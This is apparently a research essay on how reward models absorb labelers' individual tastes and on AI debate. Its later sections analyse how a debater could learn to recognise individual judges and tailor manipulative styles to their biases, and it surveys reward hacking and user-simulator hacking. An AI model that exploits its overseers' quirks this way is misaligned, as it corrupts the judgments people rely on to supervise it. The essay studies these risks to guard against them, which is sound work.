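With more than two possible answers, the reward model has to give each one a single score that fits all its comparisons at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens then. They call anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". Which labeler made the choice is one example. They proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

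Borda count of a = average over all answers b of the probability that people pick a over b

The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores, and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. Under those conditions, the answer with the highest reward is the one that does best on average against all the alternatives, which may not be the one most people would choose.

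For example, suppose six out of ten labelers rank a blunt answer first, a gentle one second and an evasive one third. The other four dislike bluntness and rank them gentle, evasive, blunt. The blunt answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The gentle answer wins only 40% of the time against the blunt one but 100% against the evasive one, for an average of 70%. So the gentle answer gets the higher reward, even though most labelers prefer the blunt one. If nobody had compared either answer with the evasive one, the blunt answer would have gotten the higher reward.

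Comparisons also leave out how much people care about the choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which makes things slightly better for most customers and much worse for those who need the money. The paper adds that labelers may have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the reward. A labeler with Eva's share of the data would have the most influence.

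### How much individual taste there is to absorb

Researchers can estimate how much a pooled reward model misses by training another one that tracks who made each choice. Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. Only one, OpenAI's 2020 dataset of Reddit post summaries, has human labels, and they used the five labelers who had contributed the most. The other two datasets simulate users with language models or existing reward models.

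The most accurate method learned an embedding for each user and a part of the reward that all users shared. The table gives its accuracy on pairs after training on the largest sets that Dong and colleagues tried, except in the last row, which reports Raj's results with a different method.

| Data | People | Pooled reward model | With individual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (Dong and colleagues) | 5 human labelers | 64% | 68% |
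| Personal-LLM (Dong and colleagues) | 8 simulated users | 74% | 88% |
| P-SOUPS (Dong and colleagues) | 6 simulated users | 49% | 86% |
| PRISM (Raj) | 1,394 human participants | 68.3% | 68.3% |

The simulated users have perfectly consistent tastes, and P-SOUPS gives its users opposite ones by design. A pooled model can do no better than guess on P-SOUPS. The 4-point gain for the human labelers is a better guide to real pools, and it is about as large as the gain Deng and colleagues found for judgments of which text was funnier.

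Even those 4 points depend on the method. Training a separate reward model for each labeler reached only 62%, probably because each model had less data to learn from. Adding the labeler's ID to the prompt gave 61%. But when Dong and colleagues started from an existing reward model, the pooled version reached 63%, the separate models 65%, and the version with IDs 66%. So for these five people, knowing who was choosing added a few points at most.

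A small average gain could still come from a few strong quirks. Suppose that knowing the labeler changes the reward model's prediction on only 10% of comparisons, and that accuracy on those comparisons rises from 30% to 70%. Overall accuracy then rises by only 4 points. Cases where a quirk matters are rare in ordinary data, but a policy writes its own answers and could learn to create such cases much more often.

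In PRISM, participants scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and Raj used those scores to correct for how each person used the scale. The correction multiplies the reward model's score by one number for each person and adds another. For people who gave few ratings, the method moves both numbers closer to the average person's. The correction reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores from 25.5 points to 23.3. It did not change predictions of which answer a person would prefer, because stretching or shifting a person's scale leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

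Existing reward models are not very good at serving different tastes either. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 of them on choosing between responses in different linguistic styles, where users would differ in which response they wanted. The best model picked the right response 49.27% of the time.

### Unreliable or just different?

Some researchers keep labelers' identities for another purpose, to give less weight to careless labelers. During training, *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 labelers is. This raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic chatbot benchmark, from 36.7% to 41.1%, and a Mistral model's from 28.8% to 31.8%, after correcting for answer length.

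Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used a more detailed model of each annotator. They assumed that every comparison has a hidden true answer, which is that the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. For each of these true answers, they estimated how often each annotator gives each label. Their algorithm starts by guessing the true answers, then uses them to estimate how reliable the annotators are, uses those estimates to revise the answers, and repeats the last two steps until the results settle. Training gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree.

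On MultiPref, most annotators had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8, averaging 0.646. The very low scores came mainly from people who had labeled too few examples for a good estimate. With the same Llama model and a standard training method, the length-corrected win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Most other combinations of model and training method also improved, but some gains were small and a few results got slightly worse.

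Huang and colleagues also report gains on HelpSteer2, but these aren't evidence about individual people. The dataset has no annotator IDs, so they treated everyone whose label came first in the list as one annotator, everyone whose label came second as another, and so on. The six resulting "annotators" had different labeling patterns, but each could be a mixture of many people.

When reliability weights improve training, that shows some labels deserve less trust than others. It doesn't show how much stable taste labelers have, because a method that assumes one true answer can't distinguish a careless labeler from a careful one with unusual preferences. If Eva were the only labeler who preferred bullet points, the method could rate her as unreliable. If she had labeled 40% of the data, she might instead pull the estimated truth towards her taste and make her colleagues look unreliable.

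Another group of methods models disagreement without recording who disagrees. A variance-aware reward model gives each answer a mean reward r and a spread s, and predicts choices with this formula:

P(a over b) = Φ( (r(a) − r(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

Φ turns its input into a probability using the normal distribution. A large spread is supposed to indicate that people would value the answer differently. But comparisons alone don't fix the scale, because doubling every r and every s leaves all the predictions the same. Fang, Han and colleagues proved this in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) and found that the plain version did about as well as an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. On MultiPref, the plain version beat Bradley-Terry by 73.2% to 71.7% on one benchmark and lost by 57.7% to 59.3% on another.

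They then added rough labels for whether each answer was poor, normal or good, which fixed the scale and raised accuracy on the first benchmark to as much as 82.1%. But these labels came from an existing reward model or a language model, so part of the gain comes from information about quality from outside the pool. Even with a correct estimate of the spread, we couldn't tell whether the same people dissented every time.

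### From the reward model to the chatbot

A chatbot can end up with a much stronger taste than its labelers had. The policy doesn't learn to give each kind of answer as often as people chose it. It learns to earn as much reward as possible, and only the penalty for moving away from its starting point restrains it. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal policy has a simple form:

probability of an answer after training ∝ probability before training × e^(reward/β)

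If the policy in Eva's pool example starts out using bullet points half the time, the ideal policy with β = 1 uses them 60% of the time, matching the votes. With β = 0.1, it uses them 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and thought the penalty might not be needed. Real training stops short of the ideal policy, and real answers differ in more than format, but a slight preference in the data can still become a near-universal pattern in the chatbot's answers.

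The people who trained the chatbot might not notice the problem. Suppose the same seven labelers compare the β = 0.1 policy with the original, in the same proportions as before, and are indifferent when both use the same format. The trained policy wins about 55% of the time, which looks like progress. With new labelers who share the tastes of Eva's six colleagues, it wins about 45% of the time, so training has made the chatbot worse for them.

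InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on simple questions, such as what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. OpenAI had told its labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the labelers had come to favour hedging and that the reward model had learned this from them. If so, the bias came from OpenAI's instructions and was shared among labelers rather than being one person's quirk.

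Chatbots don't absorb everything their reward models learn, though. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studied how annotators prioritize conflicting principles, for example when an accurate answer to a medical question might alarm the person asking. It found that reward models could closely match the annotators' priorities, but that RLHF might not be enough to pass those priorities on to the chatbot. The study measured the priorities of whole groups, so the result doesn't show what happens to one person's tastes. But it does mean that a reward model's fit to its labelers is not a reliable measure of the chatbot's fit.

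### Small errors under heavy optimisation

The policy can also exploit mistakes that no labeler ever made. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced a widely used way of measuring this. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have taken too many labels, so the paper used a "gold" reward model in their place. The gold model labeled comparisons, a second reward model learned from those labels, and a policy was trained against the second model. The gold model could then score the policy's outputs at any point. As the policy moved further from its start, its gold score first rose and then fell, a case of reward hacking. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

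The gold model served as the only labeler, so the later decline came from the second reward model's imperfect copy of a single standard, not from disagreement between people or from anyone's quirks. A chatbot's decline under heavy optimisation is therefore not by itself evidence that it has overfitted to particular labelers.

Bai and colleagues looked for the same effect with human data. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to check it. The two models' scores matched until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. But they don't describe splitting the data by labeler. If the same prolific crowdworkers appeared in both halves, both reward models would have learned their quirks, and the check would have missed any overfitting to those people. Bai and colleagues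 warned that the two models might share errors.

Reward models can also go wrong in different ways after learning from the same labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They started by pretraining five language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same data. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

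The reward models differed much more when used to pick the best of many outputs. Given 16 candidates, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave the top score to different ones more than half the time, for both summaries and chatbot answers. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, and each policy became closely fitted to the reward model used to train it.

This makes InstructGPT's gap of 2.8 points less reassuring. The cross-validation measured accuracy on ordinary comparisons, and Eisenstein and colleagues showed that equally accurate reward models can lead to quite different policies. Reward models trained on two different groups of labelers could differ even more. To find out, a developer would have to train a policy on each group's reward model and have the other group judge the results.

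### What ensembles can fix

Developers can reduce the damage by scoring each answer with several reward models and combining the scores. If one of five models mistakenly gives an off-topic answer a high score, that score has little effect on the median. A more cautious rule subtracts the standard deviation from the average, which lowers an answer's reward when the models' scores differ.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models worked better than single ones, especially when the five came from different pretraining runs. But an ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members make. Summaries still became too long when models were trained for quality and too short when they were trained for factual accuracy, and chatbots overused formulaic answer formats. Coste and colleagues were more optimistic about ensembles, but they used synthetic rather than human labels.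 *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), which reviews later research, also concludes that ensembles help but leave blind spots that a policy can exploit.

Fang and colleagues got a similar benefit from caution with a single variance-aware reward model. They selected answers by a low estimate of the reward instead of the mean, which penalized answers with a large spread. A separate, stronger reward model scored these answers higher than those selected by the mean.

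None of this removes a quirk that dominates the data. All the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles learned from the same labels, so if Eva had supplied 40% of those labels, every member would have favoured bullet points. Training the members on different labelers might work better, because their scores would differ on answers that please only some people, and a cautious rule would then lower the reward for those answers.

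## What would a debater gain by arguing differently to each judge?

A debater rewarded by each judge's own verdicts can gain from telling the judges apart, unlike a policy trained on a pooled reward model. An example with invented numbers shows what the gain depends on.

### Two judges and three styles

Suppose Ana and Dev each judge half of the debates, and the opponent always argues in the same way. The debater can stick to plain evidence, load its case with statistics or tell personal stories. These are its chances of winning:

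| Style | Ana judges | Dev judges | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain evidence | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Statistics | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Stories | 30% | 80% | 55% |

If the debater can't tell who is judging, it wins 55% at best. Now suppose it guesses, is right with probability q, and uses the style that suits its guess. It wins 80% of the time when the guess is right and 30% when it is wrong:

win rate = 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.5q

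If the debater recognises judges with accuracy q = 0.5, it wins 55% of debates, no more than it would with a single style. At q = 0.7 it wins 65%, and at q = 1 it wins 80%. Each percentage point of accuracy above 50% adds half a point to the win rate, so even a slight improvement over 50% helps. Training could therefore reward a weak ability to recognise judges and strengthen it.

A debater can also combine several weak cues to guess the judge more reliably. If five independent cues each point to the right judge 60% of the time and the debater goes with the majority, it guesses correctly about 68% of the time (q ≈ 0.68) and wins 64% of its debates. If the five cues always agreed with each other, they would be no more useful than one, and the debater would win 60%.

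The gain also depends on d, how much higher the win rate is with the right style than with the wrong one. Recognition adds d(q − 0.5) to the win rate. With q = 0.7, the 50-point difference in the table adds 10 points, while a 10-point difference would add 2.

Nobody knows how large d is for real judges, but Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, estimated how much style matters on average. They analysed verdicts from 369 people, who each judged one debate about the culprit in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a style, such as needless jargon or extra length, meant to exploit a bias. On average, this moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

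The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six model judges, so less carefully chosen rhetoric might have a smaller effect. Their result corresponds to the last column of the table, where one style gains 5 points on average. Targeting helps a debater only if styles work differently on different judges. Each person judged only one debate, so the study can't show whether a style that works on one judge backfires with another.

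### How much can the debater gain from what it sees?

A debater can't gain much from cues that reveal little about who is judging. Mutual information measures how much they reveal:

I = Σ p(j, o) ln( p(j, o) / (p(j) p(o)) )

j is the judge, and o is everything the debater sees before it argues, including the question and anything the judge or opponent has written. For each pair of judge and observation, the sum compares how often they occur together to how often they would if they were independent. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. *Information-Theoretic Confidence Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that mutual information is never negative and is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

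If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this limits what the debater can gain by adapting:

gain ≤ √(I/2)

The gain is how much better the debater does than with the best way of arguing that ignores all clues to the judge's identity. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves a bound of this form for any observation made before a decision. The paper is about search algorithms, but the proof also works when the unknown is the judge and the decision is how to argue. The case of q = 0.7 illustrates the bound.

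Before the debate, the debater thinks Ana and Dev equally likely. A cue that is right 70% of the time moves it from 50/50 to 70/30, so no probability has changed by more than 0.2. (For larger pools, the proof uses the largest change in the probability of any group of judges, known as the total variation distance.)

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a change of 0.2 in the debater's beliefs can change the expected reward of any one style by at most 0.2. Without the cue, the best single style would do at least as well as the style the debater picks after seeing it. The cue can therefore raise the debater's expected reward by at most 0.2 over always using the best single style.

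The next step brings in information. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that the total variation distance is at most √(D/2), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

D = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082

This gives √(0.082/2) ≈ 0.20, just above the true distance.

Finally, the proof averages over all the cues the debater might see. The average of D is the mutual information I, and an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality). In this example both possible cues shift the debater's beliefs equally, so I is also about 0.082 and the bound is 0.20.

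The actual gain is 0.10, from 55% to 65%. This is half the bound because the win rates range only from 0.3 to 0.8. Tuisov's version of the bound multiplies the square root by the size of that range, which gives 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10.

| Guess is right | Information (nats) | Bound on gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 70% | 0.082 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
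| 90% | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |

If I is zero, the debater faces the same mix of possible judges whatever it sees, so it can't target individual judges and only pool-level overfitting remains. But because the bound on the gain grows with the square root of I, even a little information can allow a large gain. To guarantee a gain of at most one percentage point, a developer would have to keep I below 0.0002 nats.

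Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, prove a lemma that gives the same limit in another way. If someone replaces the judge with a randomly drawn one after a debater has argued, the debater's average reward can't change by more than √(I/2), whether the debater is good or bad. This version also covers debates on many different questions, where a debater has good reasons unrelated to the judge to vary its arguments.

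Only information about the judge that reaches the argument matters. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) proves the data processing inequality, which implies that a debater's argument can't carry more information about the judge than the debater saw, though it can carry much less. If the debater notices Dev's writing style but argues as it would have anyway, it isn't targeting him.

Tuisov stresses that the bound limits the gain but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose the two possible judges are Ana and Ben, and statistics impress both equally easily. Telling them apart perfectly would take 0.69 nats but win no extra debates. The bound is also useless when recognition is good and the pool is large. With eight equally likely judges, perfect recognition takes about 2.1 nats, which puts the bound above 1, the largest gain possible.

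### Would a larger pool help?

Suppose the debater can choose from 100 arguments that are equally good on the evidence, but each judge likes some more than others. Each judge's quirks add a score to each argument, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the debater has learned all these scores.

The highest of 100 such scores is about 2.5 on average. If the debater recognises the judge, it can pick that judge's favourite argument and gain about 2.5, however many judges there are. If it must use one argument for everyone, it picks the one with the highest average score. Averages over n judges have a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the best one gains only about 2.5/√n.

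| Judges in the pool | Best argument for each judge | One argument for all | Extra gain from recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

With a new judge, the debater gains nothing on average in either case, because that judge's quirks are unrelated to those it has learned. A larger pool weakens overfitting to the pool as a whole, but it doesn't reduce what the debater gains by recognising individual judges. The advantage of recognising judges over arguing the same way to all of them therefore grows.

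Past experiments have let debaters choose from fewer than 100 arguments, though 100 is not an unreasonable number. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters used the best of 16 samples. With 16 arguments, the 2.5 in these calculations falls to about 1.8.

The debater doesn't have to recognize judges very accurately either. If it guesses wrong, it uses an argument it picked for another judge, which gains nothing on average. If it guesses right with probability q, its average gain is therefore 2.5q, which is more than it gains by using one argument for all n judges when q is above 1/√n. That threshold is 50% with four judges and 20% with 25. Random guessing would be right 25% and 4% of the time.

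A larger pool of judges does make each one harder to learn about. If developers can afford 10,000 verdicts, each of four judges supplies 2,500 and each of 25 supplies 400. Suppose the debater tries two styles equally often on one judge. The standard error of the difference in win rates is about 2 points with 2,500 verdicts and 5 points with 400. A 50-point difference would be obvious either way, but a 5-point difference could easily be missed with 400. This assumes the debater already knows which judge gave each verdict.

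Xu and Raginsky's main theorem, which is about ordinary overfitting, gives a more general version of this trade-off. If developers draw n judges independently from a wider population, the expected gap between a debater's reward with those judges and its reward with new ones is at most √(K/(2n)). K is the mutual information between the trained debater and its judges, roughly how much the debater has retained about them. If K stayed the same, increasing the pool from four judges to 25 would lower this limit by 60%. But a debater that targets individuals has to retain something about each one, so K would probably grow with the pool and the limit might not fall at all.

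Real judges' quirks aren't independent either. If any two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.2, a single argument shown to all 25 judges would gain about 1.2 instead of 0.5. About 1.0 of that would carry over to new judges from the same population, so most of the gain would come from shared bias.

Experiments with model judges show that extra judges can add little when they make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) had small language models judge whether answers were correct. The best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy when the number of model judges rose from three to seven. The mix of judges mattered more, since discussion improved the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different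 models but not of panels of copies of one model. Both studies measured panels' accuracy, not overfitting, so they bear on the independence assumption only by analogy.

### Does the opponent cancel the gain?

In the example with Ana and Dev, the opponent never reacts, but in debate training the opponent is often a copy of the same model and learns the same tricks. If both sides target the judge equally well, neither wins more often than before, so the targeting may seem harmless.

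Whether that is true depends on what targeting displaces. Suppose the honest side's evidence gives it a lead of two points on the Bradley-Terry scale, so it wins 88% of the time when both sides argue plainly. Either side can instead spend half its speaking time on the judge's weakness. That adds two points to its score but halves whatever its evidence was worth. The honest side then wins this often:

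| | Dishonest side argues plainly | Dishonest side targets |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side argues plainly | 88% | 50% |
| Honest side targets | 95% | 73% |

Each side does better by targeting each judge, whatever the other side does. So both do it, and the honest side wins 73% of the time instead of 88%. If two copies of a model took each side equally often, each would still win half the debates, so nobody could tell from their win rates that the verdicts had become less reliable.

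If targeting took no time away from the evidence, the two sides' gains would cancel and the honest side would again win 88% of debates. But the gains cancel only if both sides recognise the judge equally well in every debate. If each side guesses independently and is right 70% of the time, exactly one side is right in 42% of debates. If a correct guess is worth two points, the honest side then wins about 82% of all debates.

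The best theoretical case for cancellation comes from economics. Ravindran and Cui's *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) studies persuaders with opposed interests who choose what evidence to produce for a decision-maker. It proves that in nearly all such games, every equilibrium fully reveals the truth. Either side can always reveal everything, so each can guarantee itself at least the payoff it would get from full disclosure. Because the game is zero-sum, neither can get more. If some of the truth stayed hidden, at least one side could usually gain by producing different evidence.

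The proof requires the decision-maker to update beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule and the persuaders to have a rich enough choice of evidence, including evidence that settles the question. Ravindran and Cui show that when that choice is very limited, competition can leave the decision-maker knowing less. Debate may not meet these conditions. Ana doesn't update correctly if numbers impress her more than they should, and developers want to use debate for questions where neither side can simply show the judge the answer. Still, where one side can prove its case, knowing the judge's weaknesses should help the other side much less.

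Experiments with people also give the objection some support. In Carro and colleagues' study, reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser didn't help. But the debaters hadn't been trained against these judges and weren't told the judges' prior beliefs. The result shows that an opponent can help when neither debater knows whom it is addressing.

Extra chances to reply can partly make up for a weak judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their model judge, adding a rebuttal by the first debater raised its accuracy nearly to that of the stronger judge without a rebuttal. But their weakened judge was worse at solving the problems, which is a different weakness from having a taste that one debater has learned to exploit.

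### When would exposing the tactic pay?

The opponent could also point out the tactic to the judge, for example by saying that the other debater is using a moving story in place of evidence. In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues found that the 30% of people who correctly identified the manipulated side picked it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. The opponent's speeches were also the same with and without the manipulation, so the study didn't test what happens when the opponent points it out.

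Those figures allow a rough estimate of when an opponent should point out the tactic. Suppose the debater using it loses 15 points with each judge who notices it only because the opponent pointed it out. Suppose also that the opponent has time either to do this or to use a manipulative style of its own, which would gain it 8.6 points. Pointing out the tactic is then the better choice only if it makes at least 57% of all judges notice something they would have missed. Since 30% notice anyway, it would have to work on about four out of five of the rest. If the 15-point gap overstates the effect of noticing, even that might not be enough.

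An opponent's attempt to expose the tactic should work best when the debater is exploiting a weakness the judge wouldn't endorse, such as missing a logical fallacy. Dev, by contrast, may not mind hearing that he likes stories. Showing that the debater adapts to its audience also helps, but a single debate doesn't reveal this. When Ana hears a case full of statistics, she can't know that Dev would have heard a story.

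*Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) describes a political version of this problem. A challenger's policy lies somewhere on a line from −1 to 1, with the status quo at 0. The challenger needs both left-wing voters, whose ideal is −0.2, and right-wing voters, whose ideal is 0.4. No public message can win over both groups. But the challenger can privately tell the left that the policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, and the right that it is between −0.4 and 0.8. When the policy is in the first range, which happens 30% of the time, both statements are true and both groups vote for it.

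Only the challenger advertises in this model, and Titova notes that in earlier models with symmetric candidates, voters learned everything. Publishing all the ads would also remove the advantage, because voters would then all have the same information. The closest equivalent in debate would be to let an opponent quote what the debater had told other judges. An opponent that was a copy of the same AI model would often have used the same tactics in its own debates, so it might gain little by pointing them out.

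## How could a debater tell which judge it faces if nobody says?

A debater can learn to argue differently to Ana and Dev without seeing their names or consciously identifying them. For this to happen, something the debater sees before it argues must vary with the judge, and so must the reward it gets afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then connect the two.

### Three debates and two judges

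Suppose Ana likes to open a debate by asking how many people are affected, while Dev asks who is affected. The debater then builds its case on either statistics or personal stories. It has a score s for each opening question and uses statistics with probability σ(s), where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Both scores start at 0, so at first the debater uses each style half the time.

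After each verdict, training changes the score for the question that the judge asked:

new s = old s ± (1 − probability of the style the debater used)

The sign is plus if the debater won with statistics or lost with stories, and minus if it lost with statistics or won with stories. A short training run could go like this:

| Debate | Opening question | Style | Verdict | Chance of statistics after "how many?" | Chance of statistics after "who?" |
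|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | How many? (Ana) | Statistics | Win | 62% | 50% |
| 2 | Who? (Dev) | Statistics | Loss | 62% | 38% |
| 3 | How many? (Ana) | Stories | Loss | 75% | 38% |

After three debates, the debater is twice as likely to use statistics after Ana's usual question as after Dev's. It has no record of either judge, so if Dev asked "how many?", he would probably hear statistics too.

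Real verdicts are less predictable. With the win rates used earlier, where the right style wins 80% of debates and the wrong one 30%, Ana would sometimes reject statistics and lower the score. But from an even start, a debate with Ana still raises the score by 0.25 on average. If the question points to the right judge only 70% of the time, the average increase after "how many?" falls to 0.1, so learning is slower but goes in the same direction.

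A neural network also doesn't store a separate score for each question. When a debater wins Ana's vote by using statistics, the update probably makes it slightly more likely to use them with every judge. Dev's verdicts reduce that general tendency, and the part that depends on the question remains.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use a fuller version of this update rule in a simulation and show how to account for such changes. For any trait that is visible in a model's outputs, one update changes its average level by

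change in trait = Cov(ω, trait)

where ω is an output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. In the first debate above, ω is 1.24 for statistics and 0.76 for stories. The covariance is 0.12, which is the rise from 50% to 62%. This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, and it applies to traits that nobody meant to reward. It is bookkeeping, though, and can't predict whether a debater will pick up on its judges' questions.

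Their experiment with a language model is more informative about that. They trained the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts mentioned another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and the researchers ran each version three times. At 10% and 25%, wrong suggestions had almost no influence on the trained models. At 50%, the model from one of the three runs followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. At 75% and at 90%, the models from two of the three runs did.

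The model had only its rewards to learn from, and 12,800 scored answers per run were enough for it to learn how far to trust the suggestions. There was an exception, as one run didn't learn to follow suggestions blindly even when they were right 90% of the time. A debater's task is harder, because a suggestion contains an answer, while a judge's question only hints at which style will work.

Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, uses the term "cognitive pattern" for a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. Particular contexts can activate such a pattern, and training can strengthen it. Habits like these would qualify, for example "After a request for numbers, use statistics." Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes exploiting a reward from reasoning about it. His example of exploiting is a well-known game-playing agent whose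 boat went in circles collecting reward, although the agent had no concept of reward. A debater could likewise exploit Ana without reasoning about her, in which case its written reasoning would not mention her.

### What could give a judge away

Any difference between judges that the debater sees before its last speech can be a cue to which judge it faces. The judge's questions and comments are the most informative cues, since a classifier can use a handful of short explanations to tell a few people apart.

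The topic can also identify a judge. If Ana is a nurse who likes statistics and she hears all the medical debates, a debater could learn to use statistics whenever the question is medical. The debater would be exploiting Ana's taste, but an observer would think it had made a sensible choice for the subject. Earlier verdicts are a third possible clue, if one judge hears several debates in a row and the debater's context includes the whole session's transcript.

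Such cues can be much less obvious than a favourite question. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of features of the disease, even though nobody had set that task.

Scheduling could have a similar effect even without a cue. Suppose Ana judges every debate on Monday and the developers update the debater every hour. By the afternoon, its weights would have moved towards her taste, and when Dev takes over on Tuesday, they would start moving towards his, so the debater would be fitting whoever judged last. Mixing verdicts from all the judges in each update would prevent this.

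### Knowing a judge and reading a judge

In the three-debate example, the debater's knowledge of the judge is in its weights. The link between "how many?" and statistics builds up over many debates, so it can form only if Ana, or someone with the same habits, keeps judging. But a debater can also learn about a judge from the current transcript. If a judge it has never faced asks "Do you have any figures for that?", a capable language model can guess that figures will help persuade that judge. This can happen without a persistent judge pool, as long as the judge speaks before the debate ends.

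Research on multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn in a shared environment, has studied both kinds of adaptation. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured how closely agents fit their training partners. They trained pairs of agents in simple grid-based games, repeated each experiment several times with only the random seed changed, and then swapped partners between runs. Every agent had learned the same game by the same method, so only the new partner's habits were unfamiliar.

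In laser tag, an agent scores by hitting the other with a beam. In gathering, agents collect apples, and in pathfinding, both get a point when both reach their destinations. The table gives the two agents' combined reward per game. The last column shows the loss for agents that were instead trained against a mixture of partners.

| Game | With training partner | With a stranger | Loss | Loss after training with a mixture |
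|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, larger map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2.2% | none |

Lanctot and colleagues suggest that gathering and pathfinding show almost no loss because they don't require coordination. If so, agents overfit to a partner more when their success depends more on what the partner does. A debater's success depends entirely on what the judge does, but a judge, unlike a laser-tag partner, isn't learning at the same time.

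The agents in the main comparison didn't have to recognise anyone, because each had only one partner and learned that partner's habits as part of learning the game. The equivalent in debate is overfitting to a pool of one judge, not telling judges apart and targeting them individually.

The same thing can happen to language models. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle customer-service tasks, with another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, playing the customer. The customer's wording was highly predictable in one run and more random in another. The agent got higher rewards during training with the predictable customer. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer in retail tasks, this agent's score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply, while its score with the original customer stayed high. The agent trained with the more varied customer held steady or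 improved with GPT-4.1, and eventually outscored the first agent.

The paper calls this "user-simulator hacking" and suggests that the agent may have learned phrasings that drew extra hints from the customer. The scores could also reflect an ordinary lack of practice with other customers. Also, the simulated customer wasn't a judge, because the reward depended on whether the agent had made the right changes to a database.

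Training with a single partner doesn't always make an agent narrow. *MIMESIS* (2026) built a simulated user from human conversations and trained it to show 13 realistic behaviours. Agents that practised with one frozen version of it did better than agents that practised with GPT-5.5, whichever of nine unfamiliar models played the user. This comparison doesn't measure what an agent loses when its partner changes, but it does suggest that a varied, realistic partner teaches habits that carry over to other partners. A human judge is presumably more varied than a model at low temperature, so a debater would have more trouble finding a trick that always worked on a human.

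Unlike these studies, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can work out whom it is facing. The agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They could remember all earlier rounds. In half of the training games, the opponent was another learning agent. In the rest, it followed a randomly drawn fixed strategy, which set its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The researchers never told the agents whom they were playing.

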